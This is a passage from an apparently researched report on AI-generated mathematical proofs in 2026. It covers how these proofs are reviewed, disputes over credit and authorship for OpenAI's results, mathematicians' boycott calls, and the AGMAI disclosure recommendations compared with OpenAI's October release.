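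Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is a good idea, because readers then receive a proof together with an explanation of what it establishes. They compare it to the few days that moderators hold preprints. But they now accept that the group applying such a policy should not also set it, and they want a professional society to lead an open discussion. They will not delay any more releases until that discussion has taken place.

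They are right to separate the two roles. The weak theorem and the missing credit show that somebody needed to examine the material, but not that they had to do so privately. Volunteers did much of the checking for the Riemann hypothesis within a day, so outsiders with the files might have found the same faults sooner. The committee's case for privacy is stronger for the written proof, since a journalist could easily mistake 1,147 unexamined pages for an accepted result.

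OpenAI helped to create the committee, which raises the question of how far to trust it. The blog 4 gravitons suggests that OpenAI approached Gross because many theoretical physicists regard him as a pillar of their field and it wanted his approval. That may be so, but the committee publicly criticized both the theorem and its citations, which a group recruited only to applaud would be unlikely to do. It has also offered to examine other people's work on the same problem, and those people remain free to publish whenever they like. The Lean files are public, so nobody has to rely on the committee's word alone.

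The same blogger had expected any solution to face a social problem as well as a mathematical one. To the blogger, an outsider, it seemed that one person in the field could believe they had solved the problem while another found the solution completely unsatisfactory. Five respected physicists can make agreement more likely, particularly when one of them wrote the official question. Specialists who prefer other axioms may still take longer to persuade.

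### Other ways to win acceptance

Most results will never get a committee with a Nobel laureate in the chair. The main alternatives differ greatly in speed and in who has to do the work:

| Route | Case | Time | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited committee | Yang–Mills existence | 30 days from announcement to the statement of 25 November | Five senior physicists |
| Journal peer review | AlphaProof Nexus | About five months from first showing to publication | Referees chosen by the journal |
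| Re-proof by outsiders | Faster matrix multiplication | Under two months | Specialists who choose to take it on |
| Simplification | Navier–Stokes with a smooth force | 80 days to Lei and Ren's version | Two mathematicians |
| Clay Institute prize | Riemann hypothesis | At least two years after journal publication | The whole field, then a committee |

AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind system for finding proofs. The company showed it in May 2026, and the journal *Science* published the paper five months later, in October. That is quick for mathematics, where a referee may need more than a year to check a long proof. Referees can insist on changes before publication, which experts can't do if they first see a result on a company's website. But referees' reports are usually private, so a reader rarely knows which parts of a proof they checked line by line. Referees of a paper about an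 AI system also have to assess the company's claims about the system, which go beyond whether a theorem is correct.

Outsiders who re-prove a result have to understand it and state the theorem for themselves, so they are likely to notice if the original answered the wrong question. Outside researchers did this for OpenAI's method for multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. With the method taught in school, doubling the length of each side multiplies the work by 8. For very large matrices, OpenAI's method multiplies it by only about 4.76, because the number of steps grows as *n*<sup>2.25</sup>, where *n* is the side length. OpenAI published the method in October 2026, and by late November outside researchers had re-proved that it works, Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). OpenAI's November paper adds a proof that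 no method can do better, and formalizes the exponent in Lean. Re-proving a result takes time that researchers could spend on other work, so they are likely to do it only for results they care about.

People who simplify a proof also tend to find out which of its ideas are new. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) searches OpenAI's October manuscripts for methods that mathematicians could use elsewhere, and separates new devices from combinations of known ones. It classes as new a device from a manuscript on the ionization conjecture, which says roughly that an atom can hold only a limited number of extra electrons, however heavy its nucleus. The proof uses an imaginary, blurred measurement of the electrons' positions that does not record which electron is which. Looking only at cases with an unlikely result adds some energy, but the amount depends on the logarithm of the result's probability,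 not on the number of electrons. If the electrons were arranged very differently from what a standard approximation predicts, selecting those cases would produce a state with less energy than known estimates allow.

Another October manuscript shows that a fluid under a suitable force can carry out any computation. *What the Machine Invented* finds familiar ingredients in the proof, which starts with a flow, works out the force from it, and uses existing ideas about reversible computing and about imitating a computer with a moving system. Such a combination can be valuable, and specialists may disagree with some of the classifications. Still, someone deciding which of several hundred manuscripts to read first would find a list of each proof's ingredients more useful than a list of successful Lean checks.

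The Clay Institute is the slowest to decide, and deliberately so. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out conditions that it approved in 2018:

- A complete solution must appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute. The institute accepts no direct submissions.
- At least two years must pass after publication, during which mathematicians examine the solution rigorously.
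- The solution must win general acceptance. As evidence, the institute may consider articles, conferences and awards by other people.
- If the institute thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three members, including at least two experts in the area.

Alpöge's Lean code and short note are not a refereed publication, so the two-year wait has probably not begun for the Riemann hypothesis. The institute can relax its conditions on what counts as a suitable publication if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. That would help with an unusual format, but the rules have no similar exception to the two-year wait. A proof of Yang–Mills existence without the mass gap would not qualify, because it answers only half of the official problem.

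On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged that the rules came from a time when formal proof checking was much less developed, but said that their principles remained valid. The institute wants "rigorous human understanding" as well as correctness. The two-year wait makes more sense for understanding than for correctness. Lean settled in about a day whether Alpöge's proof was valid, but people may need more than two years to understand 17 million lines of code.

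The wait also gives the institute time to work out who deserves credit. Under its rules, it will pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it may split the prize between the solver and the people who had those insights. If it cannot settle the attribution, it may award nothing. It does not explain its decisions to the people whose solutions it evaluates, and it keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years unless its board and scientific advisers agree to release them sooner.

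### The shortage of referees

According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts cover 372 families of results, and about half of them were unverified at release. Buzzard reports on Xena that OpenAI had retracted three of the papers by 12 November because of a sign error. None of the three had come with Lean code. To find any other errors, people will have to read several hundred more papers without knowing which are worth the effort.

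According to First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 experts took a week in October to review the third round of First Proof, which consisted of five AI systems' answers to ten problems, or 50 solutions. The experts did not know which system had written which solution. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, which fixed a weakness of the previous round, where a correct proof could pass despite poor citations. At the same rate, the same experts would need more than 14 weeks to review OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, and probably much longer, since First Proof had chosen problems with human proofs of at most 12 pages.

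Journals rarely pay their referees. Most are professors and younger researchers who do the work because they expect others to referee their papers in return. A lab that sends out hundreds of manuscripts relies on the same small group, but its models do not referee anyone's papers. The members of AGMAI are also unpaid, and the experts on the Exponential Time Hypothesis reportedly turned down payment. They had good reason to, because people might have doubted a favorable verdict from someone paid by OpenAI. Payment through a foundation or a journal would reduce that problem, but it would not produce more specialists in fields such as four-dimensional quantum field theory. The Yang–Mills committee, which is trying to recruit experts, has already warned that it cannot promise to review every submission.

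The Association for Human Mathematics urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its *Statements* (2026) calls the October release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power." A boycott would free up some of researchers' time, but it would leave mistaken proofs in circulation for longer. That would hurt students who built on those proofs more than it would hurt OpenAI.

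Human authors who use AI are also adding to the load. STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says the conference adopted them because AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

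The limit of five papers per author has not kept the total down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions. If each paper needs three reviews, the committee will need almost 5,000 reviews. A per-author limit mainly stops a few people from submitting dozens of papers, and does little when many more people submit one or two.

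Making submissions public should discourage people from sending in papers that would embarrass them, and it lets readers outside the committee report mistakes. But it also tells reviewers who wrote each paper, which may favor famous authors over unknown ones. The video is the most promising of the three measures, because it moves some of the work from the reviewer to the author. An author who doesn't understand a proof could read out a script that a model wrote, but would find it harder to explain why the main step works. A reviewer can check for that explanation before spending several days on the paper.

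## Credit for earlier work, and what careless credit costs a lab

A proof can be valid, and experts can accept it, even if it doesn't credit the people whose ideas it uses. The Yang–Mills committee complained in November 2026 that OpenAI had omitted such credit, and other mathematicians had made similar complaints in May and August. Such complaints often mix up four faults that need different evidence.

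### Four ways to get credit wrong

- Overclaiming: a lab announces as new something that was already in print.
- Uncredited use: a proof takes an idea from somebody's work without citing it.
- Unsearched rediscovery: the lab's model reaches a known idea independently, and nobody looks for an earlier source.
- Omission: the lab leaves out a person who contributed to the work.

Overclaiming is the easiest to prove, because anyone who finds the earlier paper can compare it with the announcement. Omission usually leaves evidence such as emails, drafts and records of who ran the model. The dispute over whether OpenAI tried to keep Alpöge off a paper depends on such evidence.

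When a model wrote the proof, it is much harder to tell whether an idea was taken from an earlier paper without credit or rediscovered without anyone searching the literature. One can ask whether a human author had read the earlier paper, heard its author speak or cited it before. A model trained on most of the mathematical literature has probably processed the paper, but it may still have worked out the idea from more basic facts. The best public evidence of copying is a detail that nobody would reinvent, like the labels from Richard Schwartz's paper that turned up in two First Proof solutions. Without such a detail, an investigator would need the training data and the full record of the model's work. They might find that the model had looked up the paper, or they could train a similar model without the paper and see whether the idea still appeared, which would be very expensive.

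Labs rarely release the data or the record. Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that claims about AI reasoning are therefore unscientific by Karl Popper's standard, which requires that evidence could in principle refute a claim. The same secrecy protects a lab from a firm finding of plagiarism. Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American in May that it would be "professional malpractice" for a human who knew the earlier results behind the unit-distance proof not to credit them. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the model "knew" those results in the relevant sense.

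Authors customarily cite the earlier source in either case, so a lab can add a reference without settling the question. The answer mainly affects how much blame the lab deserves.

### The Erdős announcement of October 2025

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a paper with a solution.

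Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, who had also publicized the work, acknowledged that the model had found only solutions already in the literature, and said he knew how hard such searching was. Futurism's *Do the Math* concluded that ChatGPT seemed to have copied someone else's homework. The comparison is unfair, because the model had supplied references to the papers. It had done a useful literature search, which people at OpenAI had misdescribed.

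This was therefore a clear case of overclaiming, which OpenAI could correct quickly because anyone could read the papers. But when OpenAI announced its unit-distance result the next year, eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* cited the deleted post to explain why the new claim faced scrutiny.

### Ten results from Astra

OpenAI's ten results of 1 August 2026 were new theorems, so the complaints about them are harder to judge. The announcement originally said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within days, specialists in two of the ten areas objected.

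The first objection concerned sphere packing, the question of how much of space equal balls can fill without overlapping. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed how to get an upper limit from a single function *f*. Its Fourier transform, *g*, describes *f* as a mixture of waves. The two functions must have the same nonzero value at the origin, *g* must never be negative, and *f* must never be positive at a distance of *r* or more. The fraction of space that the balls fill is then at most the volume of a ball of radius *r*/2, so a smaller *r* gives a better limit.

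OpenAI's model worked out the best limit this method can give when the number of dimensions *n* is very large. The limit shrinks roughly as 2<sup>−0.6044*n*</sup>, compared with 2<sup>−0.5990*n*</sup> for the record that had stood since 1978. Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, says in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) that he is "deeply impressed" by this, but he recognized a step from a paper he had written with Cohn.

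The step uses the Mellin transform, which turns a function of distance into a function of a complex number *s*:

*M<sub>f</sub>*(*s*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *f*(*x*) *x*<sup>*s*−1</sup> d*x*

Cohn and Miller (2016), in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing*, applied it to the functions that Cohn and Elkies had introduced, using the formula

*M<sub>g</sub>*(*s*) = *π*<sup>*n*/2−*s*</sup> · Γ(*s*/2) / Γ((*n* − *s*)/2) · *M<sub>f</sub>*(*n* − *s*),

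where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to complex numbers. Taking the Fourier transform therefore just swaps *s* with *n* − *s* and multiplies by a known factor. The same formula appears in OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, an account of the ten proofs that a model wrote from the original reasoning. The notation is different, but replacing *s* with *n*/2 − *it* in Cohn and Miller's version gives OpenAI's exactly.

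Cohn and Miller used the formula to study patterns in the best functions for 8 and 24 dimensions, whereas OpenAI's model used it to show that *r* cannot be much smaller than √*n*/*π* in high dimensions, then built functions that come as close to this limit as one likes. Cohn and Miller called the formula "a short calculation" and referred readers to a textbook, rather than claiming it as a discovery. But they had already applied the Mellin transform to this problem, and Miller says OpenAI presented that step as its first innovation.

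Miller also says OpenAI did not cite the 2016 paper. flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a hostile commentary on OpenAI's publicity, says the main manuscript does cite it, once, for a preliminary step. The two may be describing different documents. Miller's page references match the model-written account, which cites a textbook and a handbook for the formula and does not list his paper. The commentary also appeared after OpenAI had promised to update the manuscript, so the company may have added the citation later.

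Miller thinks the 2016 paper was surely in the training data, and asks what else could explain the resemblance. The resemblance is weak evidence, because a standard formula looks much the same whoever derives it. He has stronger evidence that nobody searched properly, since the 2016 paper was the first result when he typed "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" into Google. An hour later, OpenAI's own publication ranked above it.

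### The group that permutations cannot imitate

The second objection concerned the non-sofic group, a group that permutations of finite sets cannot closely approximate. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge until he read it as he would a human's paper. He and his colleagues found that the key step combined ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019.

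In the 2016 paper, Gábor Kun showed that any close imitation by shuffles of a group with property (T), a strong rigidity condition, essentially breaks into expanders. These are networks so well connected that detaching a large part requires cutting many links. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom studied the case of a single expander, where any second group that commutes with the first must be easy to approximate with finite groups.

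Astra's model had to get from many expanders to one. It found a way to match up the separate pieces and extract a single expander that could carry a second group. For that group it chose Thompson's group *V*, which finite groups cannot approximate in the required way. The resulting contradiction shows that the whole construction is not sofic. Thom called the key step "creative and at the same time elementary".

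HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network that includes Kun's institute, points out that the manuscript names Kun's theorem and the Kun–Thom theorem as the two principal inputs to this part of the proof. Fournier-Facio accepts that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best with the citations, and blames the company's publicity. The fault here was overclaiming in the announcement. The theorem was new, but the two papers show that people had been making progress.

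Thom also suspects that OpenAI trained a model on his ChatGPT sessions, which is a separate and more serious matter. Notebookcheck reports that he and a colleague in Dresden had spent months using those sessions to work on the expander matching problem. After the announcement, he asked Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher, whether this had happened. He says the answer was misleading. OpenAI has not publicly addressed his posts.

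If the sessions did contribute, their ideas were used without credit, and no literature search could have caught this because the ideas were unpublished. The overlap is suggestive, since Thom was working on the same step that Astra supplied. But that step is also the obvious gap between the two published theorems, so a model working only from the papers would also have had to address it.

### The charge of misconduct and OpenAI's reply

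Miller went further when he spoke to Scientific American than he had in his written statement. He accused OpenAI of deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others", said the problem looked systematic and thought it pointed to research misconduct. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's standards and promised "small updates" to the paper that week, in line with academic practice.

OpenAI also removed the sentence about a decade without progress. Its announcement now says that each result resolves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on one. The revised page kept its original date and had no correction notice, according to flyingpenguin. On 16 August Miller updated his statement to say that he had still not heard from the company.

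There is reasonable evidence that the problem is systematic. Wood described uncredited ideas in May, three months before Miller did, and the Yang–Mills committee found more in the autumn. There is much less evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to hide a source. Miller suggests in his statement that the company either was careless or can no longer trace ideas its model absorbed from the literature. He says he would like to believe the second explanation.

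The US government's rules for the research it funds count plagiarism as misconduct if it is intentional, knowing or reckless, but not if it is an honest error. A critic could argue that OpenAI was reckless to skip an easy search after Wood's warning. In its defense, OpenAI can point to the long bibliography and the prominent credit to Kun and Thom, which are hard to reconcile with a policy of concealing sources. On the public evidence, the sphere-packing case looks more careless than deliberate.

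### Who signs the proof

Miller had trouble complaining partly because the publication gave no contact address. Mathematics papers normally name their authors, so a reader who spots a missing citation can write to one of them. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the 249-page manuscript instead credited "an internal OpenAI model", while data in the accompanying code repository named Astra and Codex.

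OpenAI argues that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and real human intellectual work. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean files, and the company takes responsibility for their correctness. But Miller had not said that the theorem was wrong, and taking responsibility for correctness leaves open who will fix the bibliography.

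The computer scientist Lance Fortnow had discussed the same difficulty in May, after OpenAI published its unit-distance proof with the company as the only author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. OpenAI had complied in a sense, by naming the organization and not the model.

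Fortnow's co-blogger had named the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof. Bubeck objected that the whole company had achieved the result, and that it was wrong to single out the people "at the end of the funnel". Fortnow agreed, and compared the paper to the one confirming the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" at the top and nearly 3,000 names at the end. He thinks that if OpenAI sends the paper to a journal, it should likewise list everyone who worked on the model, with at least one corresponding author to handle the legal questions. One of his readers suspected that OpenAI had left out the names as marketing before selling shares to the public.

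Fortnow would not list the mathematicians whose papers trained the model as authors, because researchers cite the work they rely on and do not add its authors to their own papers. He thinks OpenAI is the author of what a model produces while only OpenAI can use it, but that the model becomes a tool once the company releases it. In his view, someone outside OpenAI who then solves an open problem with it, even with one prompt, should disclose how they used it but need not add OpenAI as a coauthor.

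Oddly, this means that if an OpenAI employee and a professor typed the same prompt into the same model a few months apart and got the same proof, the first proof would belong to OpenAI and the second to the professor. Neither person would have contributed more than the other.

The distinction makes more sense if authorship is mainly about responsibility. Before release, only the lab can run the model again, inspect its reasoning and answer questions about it. After release, the professor can do much of this too. The professor still cannot see the training data, but can search the literature and take responsibility for the citations.

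Another of Fortnow's examples shows what happens if authorship depends on ideas instead. A professor writes a paper by email with a student and believes they are contributing equally, then learns that the student mostly passed the emails to ChatGPT and sent back its answers. Fortnow would remove the student's name but thinks it would feel strange for the professor to publish alone. By the same reasoning, an employee who only pasted in a prompt did not earn authorship of the unit-distance proof. One reader pointed out that, according to the paper, AI also generated the prompt.

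Perhaps nobody at the lab devised the proof, but someone can still take responsibility for it. The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to "affirm the humanity of authorship", as Math Scholar summarizes it, which seems to contradict OpenAI's position. A lab could satisfy both by naming the people responsible for the paper, including its citations, and stating plainly that a model found the proof.

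Journals may not settle how much credit a human author deserves for work done with AI. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, sees a consensus emerging on the editorial boards he belongs to that journals should judge the mathematics and not how much of it AI contributed. He agrees, but points out that hiring, tenure and prize committees have long treated publication in a good journal as a sign of the author's ability. Those committees will have to find out for themselves what a human author did.

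### Calls to stop working with OpenAI

OpenAI also lost some goodwill over the ten results. Tasmin, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, responded to them with the essay *Mathematicians need to act*, which urges mathematicians not to collaborate with AI companies for the foreseeable future. It advises against taking jobs or internships at these companies, checking proofs for them, joining scientific partnerships or accepting free subscriptions. OpenAI had just announced free access to its best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians.

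Tasmin argues partly that mathematicians have bargaining power, because the companies need them to validate proofs, improve papers and lend products prestige, and they can refuse to do so. One of the grievances is that language models often credit the wrong person or nobody, which Tasmin says suits companies whose value rises when their systems look more original. But Tasmin is at least as concerned about students losing the problems they learn from and mathematicians losing control of their field, and even perfect citations would not address those concerns.

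The same is true of the boycott call that the Association for Human Mathematics issued the day after the October release. Its statement mentions that OpenAI is defending lawsuits over alleged plagiarism and copyright infringement. Its main complaints are that mathematicians never asked for the work, and that OpenAI claimed legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the group's first request, which was to stop testing advanced problems on internal models.

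It is hard to tell how many people have followed either call. One reader told Tasmin that the non-sofic result had tempted them to use AI in their research, but that the essay had put them off. OpenAI could still recruit leading experts in October, though the computer scientists among them reportedly would not take its money or certify its proof. If a poor reputation contributed to those conditions, it has not stopped experts from helping OpenAI, but it has made their endorsement harder to get.

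### Sharing less

Tasmin also gives a personal example of why researchers might become secretive: an unfinished proof that combines a technique from one paper with an observation from an older theory. A person who heard the strategy would need three to six months to carry it out and write about 70 pages, and colleagues would think badly of anyone who used a young researcher's strategy in this way. Tasmin guesses that a leading model could do the same work for about $200.

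Some of Auffinger's colleagues will no longer post preprints. This is another early sign that mathematicians are sharing less, but nobody has measured how much less. Public models would still pose much of this threat no matter how carefully OpenAI cited its sources.

Careless credit still makes the problem worse. Someone who describes an idea at a conference accepts that another person may finish it first, but expects at least a citation. If an AI-written proof may omit that citation, the speaker has less reason to share the idea. Unpublished work is even more sensitive. Axios said the Navier–Stokes dispute raised a core question of trust, whether researchers can safely use labs' tools on unpublished discoveries. A lab that sells research tools needs customers to believe they can, so Thom's complaint could do more commercial damage than Miller's, even if nobody proves it.

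### Those who carried on

Many mathematicians are angry with the labs but use their models anyway. Baker uses AI to prove and formalize theorems, write software and check exam papers. He shares colleagues' anger at companies that promote their systems while playing down the mathematicians who made the results possible. He was upset that much of the news coverage of Navier–Stokes didn't mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. He keeps using the tools because they help him understand mathematics, and because he thinks AI is here to stay whether or not mathematicians approve of it.

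Jacob Tsimerman, known for solving hard problems in number theory, decided to leave research mathematics for a job at OpenAI. He expects that within a few years people will be unable to compete with AI agents at his kind of work. Someone who believes this may see little point in a boycott.

Other researchers avoid AI for reasons unrelated to credit. Monash Lens reports that Saul Freedman, because of AI's environmental and social effects, asked his coauthor not to use it at any stage of their work on highly symmetric networks. They solved a problem that had been the subject of dozens of papers over several decades. Two colleagues then told the coauthor that they had tried language models on the problem without success.

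The specialists whose work Astra used have built on its proof. According to MathWorld, Kun and Thom strengthened part of the argument, and Fournier-Facio constructed another non-sofic group with additional properties. Thom also reworked a further AI-generated argument for a result he announced with Sandhu about a non-sofic group that is hyperbolic, a geometric property. Their construction uses ingredients from another OpenAI result.

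## What labs are asked to disclose, and what they have disclosed

Miller found the paper he thought OpenAI had overlooked with just a Google search, but only OpenAI knew how many other problems its model had failed to solve. Between June and September 2026, mathematicians wrote increasingly specific lists of what they wanted labs to disclose. OpenAI's release of 6 October was the first large test of those lists.

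### The Leiden Declaration and OpenAI's August statement

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* began with a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. About 60 people attended, including philosophers, historians and people who had worked in industry. A working group of 16 then spent eight months on the text and published it on 2 June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union.

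Most of its recommendations are for mathematicians. They should add a section to each paper disclosing the software and computing resources they used. Because AI tools are bad at crediting ideas, authors should make an extra effort to find their sources, and say so if they can't. The working group also objects to companies that announce results in press releases or blog posts without giving others enough information to evaluate them.

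The working group asks much less of companies directly, and concedes that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions. It wants collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet the standards mathematicians expect of their colleagues. It also wants employees and contributors to be free to speak openly about a company's policies. These standards suit a paper whose human authors used an AI tool, but they don't cover a proof that a company's own model wrote and nobody understands. They also don't mention failed attempts.

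When OpenAI published its ten results on 1 August, it expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effect on mathematics, including the declaration's signers. OpenAI said a technology company could not on its own answer the questions such systems raise. It promised honest attribution, took responsibility for correctness and called widespread access fundamental. It also identified the model, gave the total cost of the computation and published the model's narration of its thinking for every result.

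That was a reasonable disclosure of tools by the declaration's standard. But OpenAI called the ten results "a selection", and Willison (2026) noticed the same day that the company had not said how many problems it had tried without success. Readers knew the cost of the ten solutions, but not how much OpenAI had spent in total, including on failed attempts.

### Should a proof come with an account of method?

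The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Peter Woit suggested in *A Modest Proposal* that anyone who obtains a proof with AI agents should explain in detail how they used them, a rule borrowed from experimental science. For Navier–Stokes, he wanted to know which agents and training data OpenAI had used, and what prompts it gave the agents and when. Other researchers could then learn the methods, and the dates would help to settle disputes over priority. Journals could treat a result that came from typing "solve problem X" differently from one that required human insight.

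A commenter called Andrew objected that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics. He said nobody asks human authors to make their inspiration repeatable, and an author might think about a problem for years before the answer suddenly comes to them. Michael Bussmann added that published descriptions of experiments are seldom detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. He asked why anyone should demand more of a language model than of a person if an AI-written paper states the problem correctly, cites the relevant work and gives a complete proof. Woit replied that he was not asking for reproducibility. He thinks mathematicians need to know how these tools produce results before they can decide how to deal with them.

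A valid proof establishes a theorem no matter who or what found it, so the objection is right about the theorem. But a lab usually also claims that its model found the proof with little or no help, and the proof is not evidence for that. Human authors rarely make a comparable claim about themselves, and when they do, colleagues can question them at a seminar.

The Navier–Stokes proof shows how much such descriptions can vary. According to another commenter on Woit's post, Buckmaster said he had been told the model had "simply been given the problem statement". OpenAI's account describes thousands of agents, with staff passing the best ideas between groups. Both accounts could be true if the agents began with only the statement, but a mathematician who wanted to use the same method would learn far more from OpenAI's longer one.

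### How AGMAI began

By 21 September OpenAI's new model had resolved more than 100 open problems. OpenAI said the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and prompted internal discussions about how to inform the field. After the Fields medallists published their declaration, the company had approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. The mathematicians agreed with OpenAI to form an independent group instead and invited others to join, according to AGMAI's website. The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the new results.

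The nine members include Gowers, Hairer, Melanie Matchett Wood, the physicist Edward Witten and Ulrike Tillmann, a vice president of the International Mathematical Union. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Wood told The Harvard Crimson that the group would advise any AI company that wanted its help (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

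Hairer says that only the nine members take part in their conversations, and that the institute provides their technical, legal and communications support. They have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". A lab could hardly show them unpublished results without some confidentiality, but it means outsiders can't see everything behind the group's advice.

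Hairer expected labs to use the group's statements for publicity, and knew they could ignore its advice. He joined partly because he thought mathematicians who refused to tell a lab how to do better would have little right to complain afterwards. Jerome Buzzi, replying to Hairer's post, doubted that such advice was useful. He wrote that if the companies had wanted to meet academic standards, they could easily have hired academics to help.

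In its first recommendations, AGMAI asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. An OpenAI employee is less free than AGMAI to criticize the company in public, though Buzzi is right that OpenAI could have learned to cite papers without AGMAI's help.

AGMAI also invited comments through an online form and received more than 600 replies in about a week. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the profession. AGMAI says a "clear plurality" supported its recommendations, meaning more respondents favored them than any alternative, but possibly fewer than half.

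### Results that somebody understands, and results that nobody does

AGMAI published its recommendations on 29 September. For labs that won't stop, it suggests two procedures, and which one applies depends on whether anybody understands the paper.

If a responsible mathematician fully understands a proof, they should publish it in the usual way, by posting a preprint, submitting the paper to a journal and giving talks about it. According to Harvard CMSA, participants in the Harvard summit in October proposed that authors on larger teams should understand the paper collectively "at a granular level" if their roles are not clearly distinguished. A check by a proof assistant or an AI model doesn't relieve the authors of that responsibility.

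AGMAI asks for much more if nobody understands the result. Before releasing it, the lab should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that first introduced them, even if its model found the ideas independently. This would resolve much of Miller's complaint without anyone having to prove that a model copied his work.

AGMAI also says the lab should have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. It criticizes papers "full of wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology", and Yuen had a similar complaint about the quantum parallel repetition paper. AGMAI accepts that current models may not cite or explain as well as mathematicians, but says a lab must still do its best.

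The papers should then go into a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls. Each paper needs a permanent, citable identifier, and the repository must record later changes. AGMAI would also like readers to be able to comment there. The record of changes matters because a reader who saw only the revised page of OpenAI's August announcement could not tell what Miller and Fournier-Facio had objected to.

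AGMAI's next request is close to Woit's proposal. For each result, the lab should publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost of the computation. AGMAI also encourages labs to release the model's first, unedited output. That output could have helped Wood and her colleagues trace the ideas in the unit-distance proof.

Labs should formalize proofs as far as possible and include a challenge file. If formalization would cause an unacceptable delay, they can release the paper first and state clearly how much of it a computer has checked.

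The lab should also document how it came to use AI on each problem. If it releases many results together, it should publish another document that lists them all, explains how the lab chose the problems, and gives the number of problems of comparable difficulty that its models tried and failed to solve.

Finally, the lab should help pay for people to understand the results, and pay more for important or complicated ones. AGMAI wants existing nonprofits that know how to award grants to distribute this money, rather than AGMAI or the lab. That would make it harder for a lab to fund only the experts who praise its work.

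Some of these requests conflict. AGMAI wants labs to release significant results as soon as possible, but a proper literature search for hundreds of papers takes time. OpenAI released its results only a week after AGMAI made its recommendations.

### The release of 6 October

OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, sorted into 372 groups of results. The company said almost all of them came from one agent responding to one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) gives the same account.

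One of the most surprising results was about the zeros of the zeta function. Mathematicians knew that the real part of every nontrivial zero lies between 0 and 1, but nobody had ruled out any strip of values in that range, however thin. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no nontrivial zero has a real part below 1/8 either, so the result excludes a quarter of the range. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the number theorist Calegari, who said nobody had imagined that anyone could prove so much without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis six weeks later.

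Another manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The new proof is 62 pages long but relies on two other new manuscripts in the release, so anyone checking it has to check those too.

In *OpenAI Math Collection*, posted online within a day, Fortnow (2026) catalogued the results in and around computer science and put a badge on those that had Lean proofs. It also lists a proof that five colors are not enough to color the plane if points exactly one unit apart must have different colors.

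The table compares the release with what AGMAI had asked for. Information about the release comes from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* unless the table names another source.

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | Declined, because it says these tests help it develop research tools faster |
| Search the literature | Promised better citations in future releases |
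| Write readable papers | Promised better exposition in future releases; Wilton found the quality varied wildly |
| Use a repository that no lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts | Did so for ten results, according to Leech and colleagues |
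| Summarize the model's reasoning | Did so for ten results |
| Give the time and cost | Estimated the computing in hours of ChatGPT Pro use, about three for the average result |
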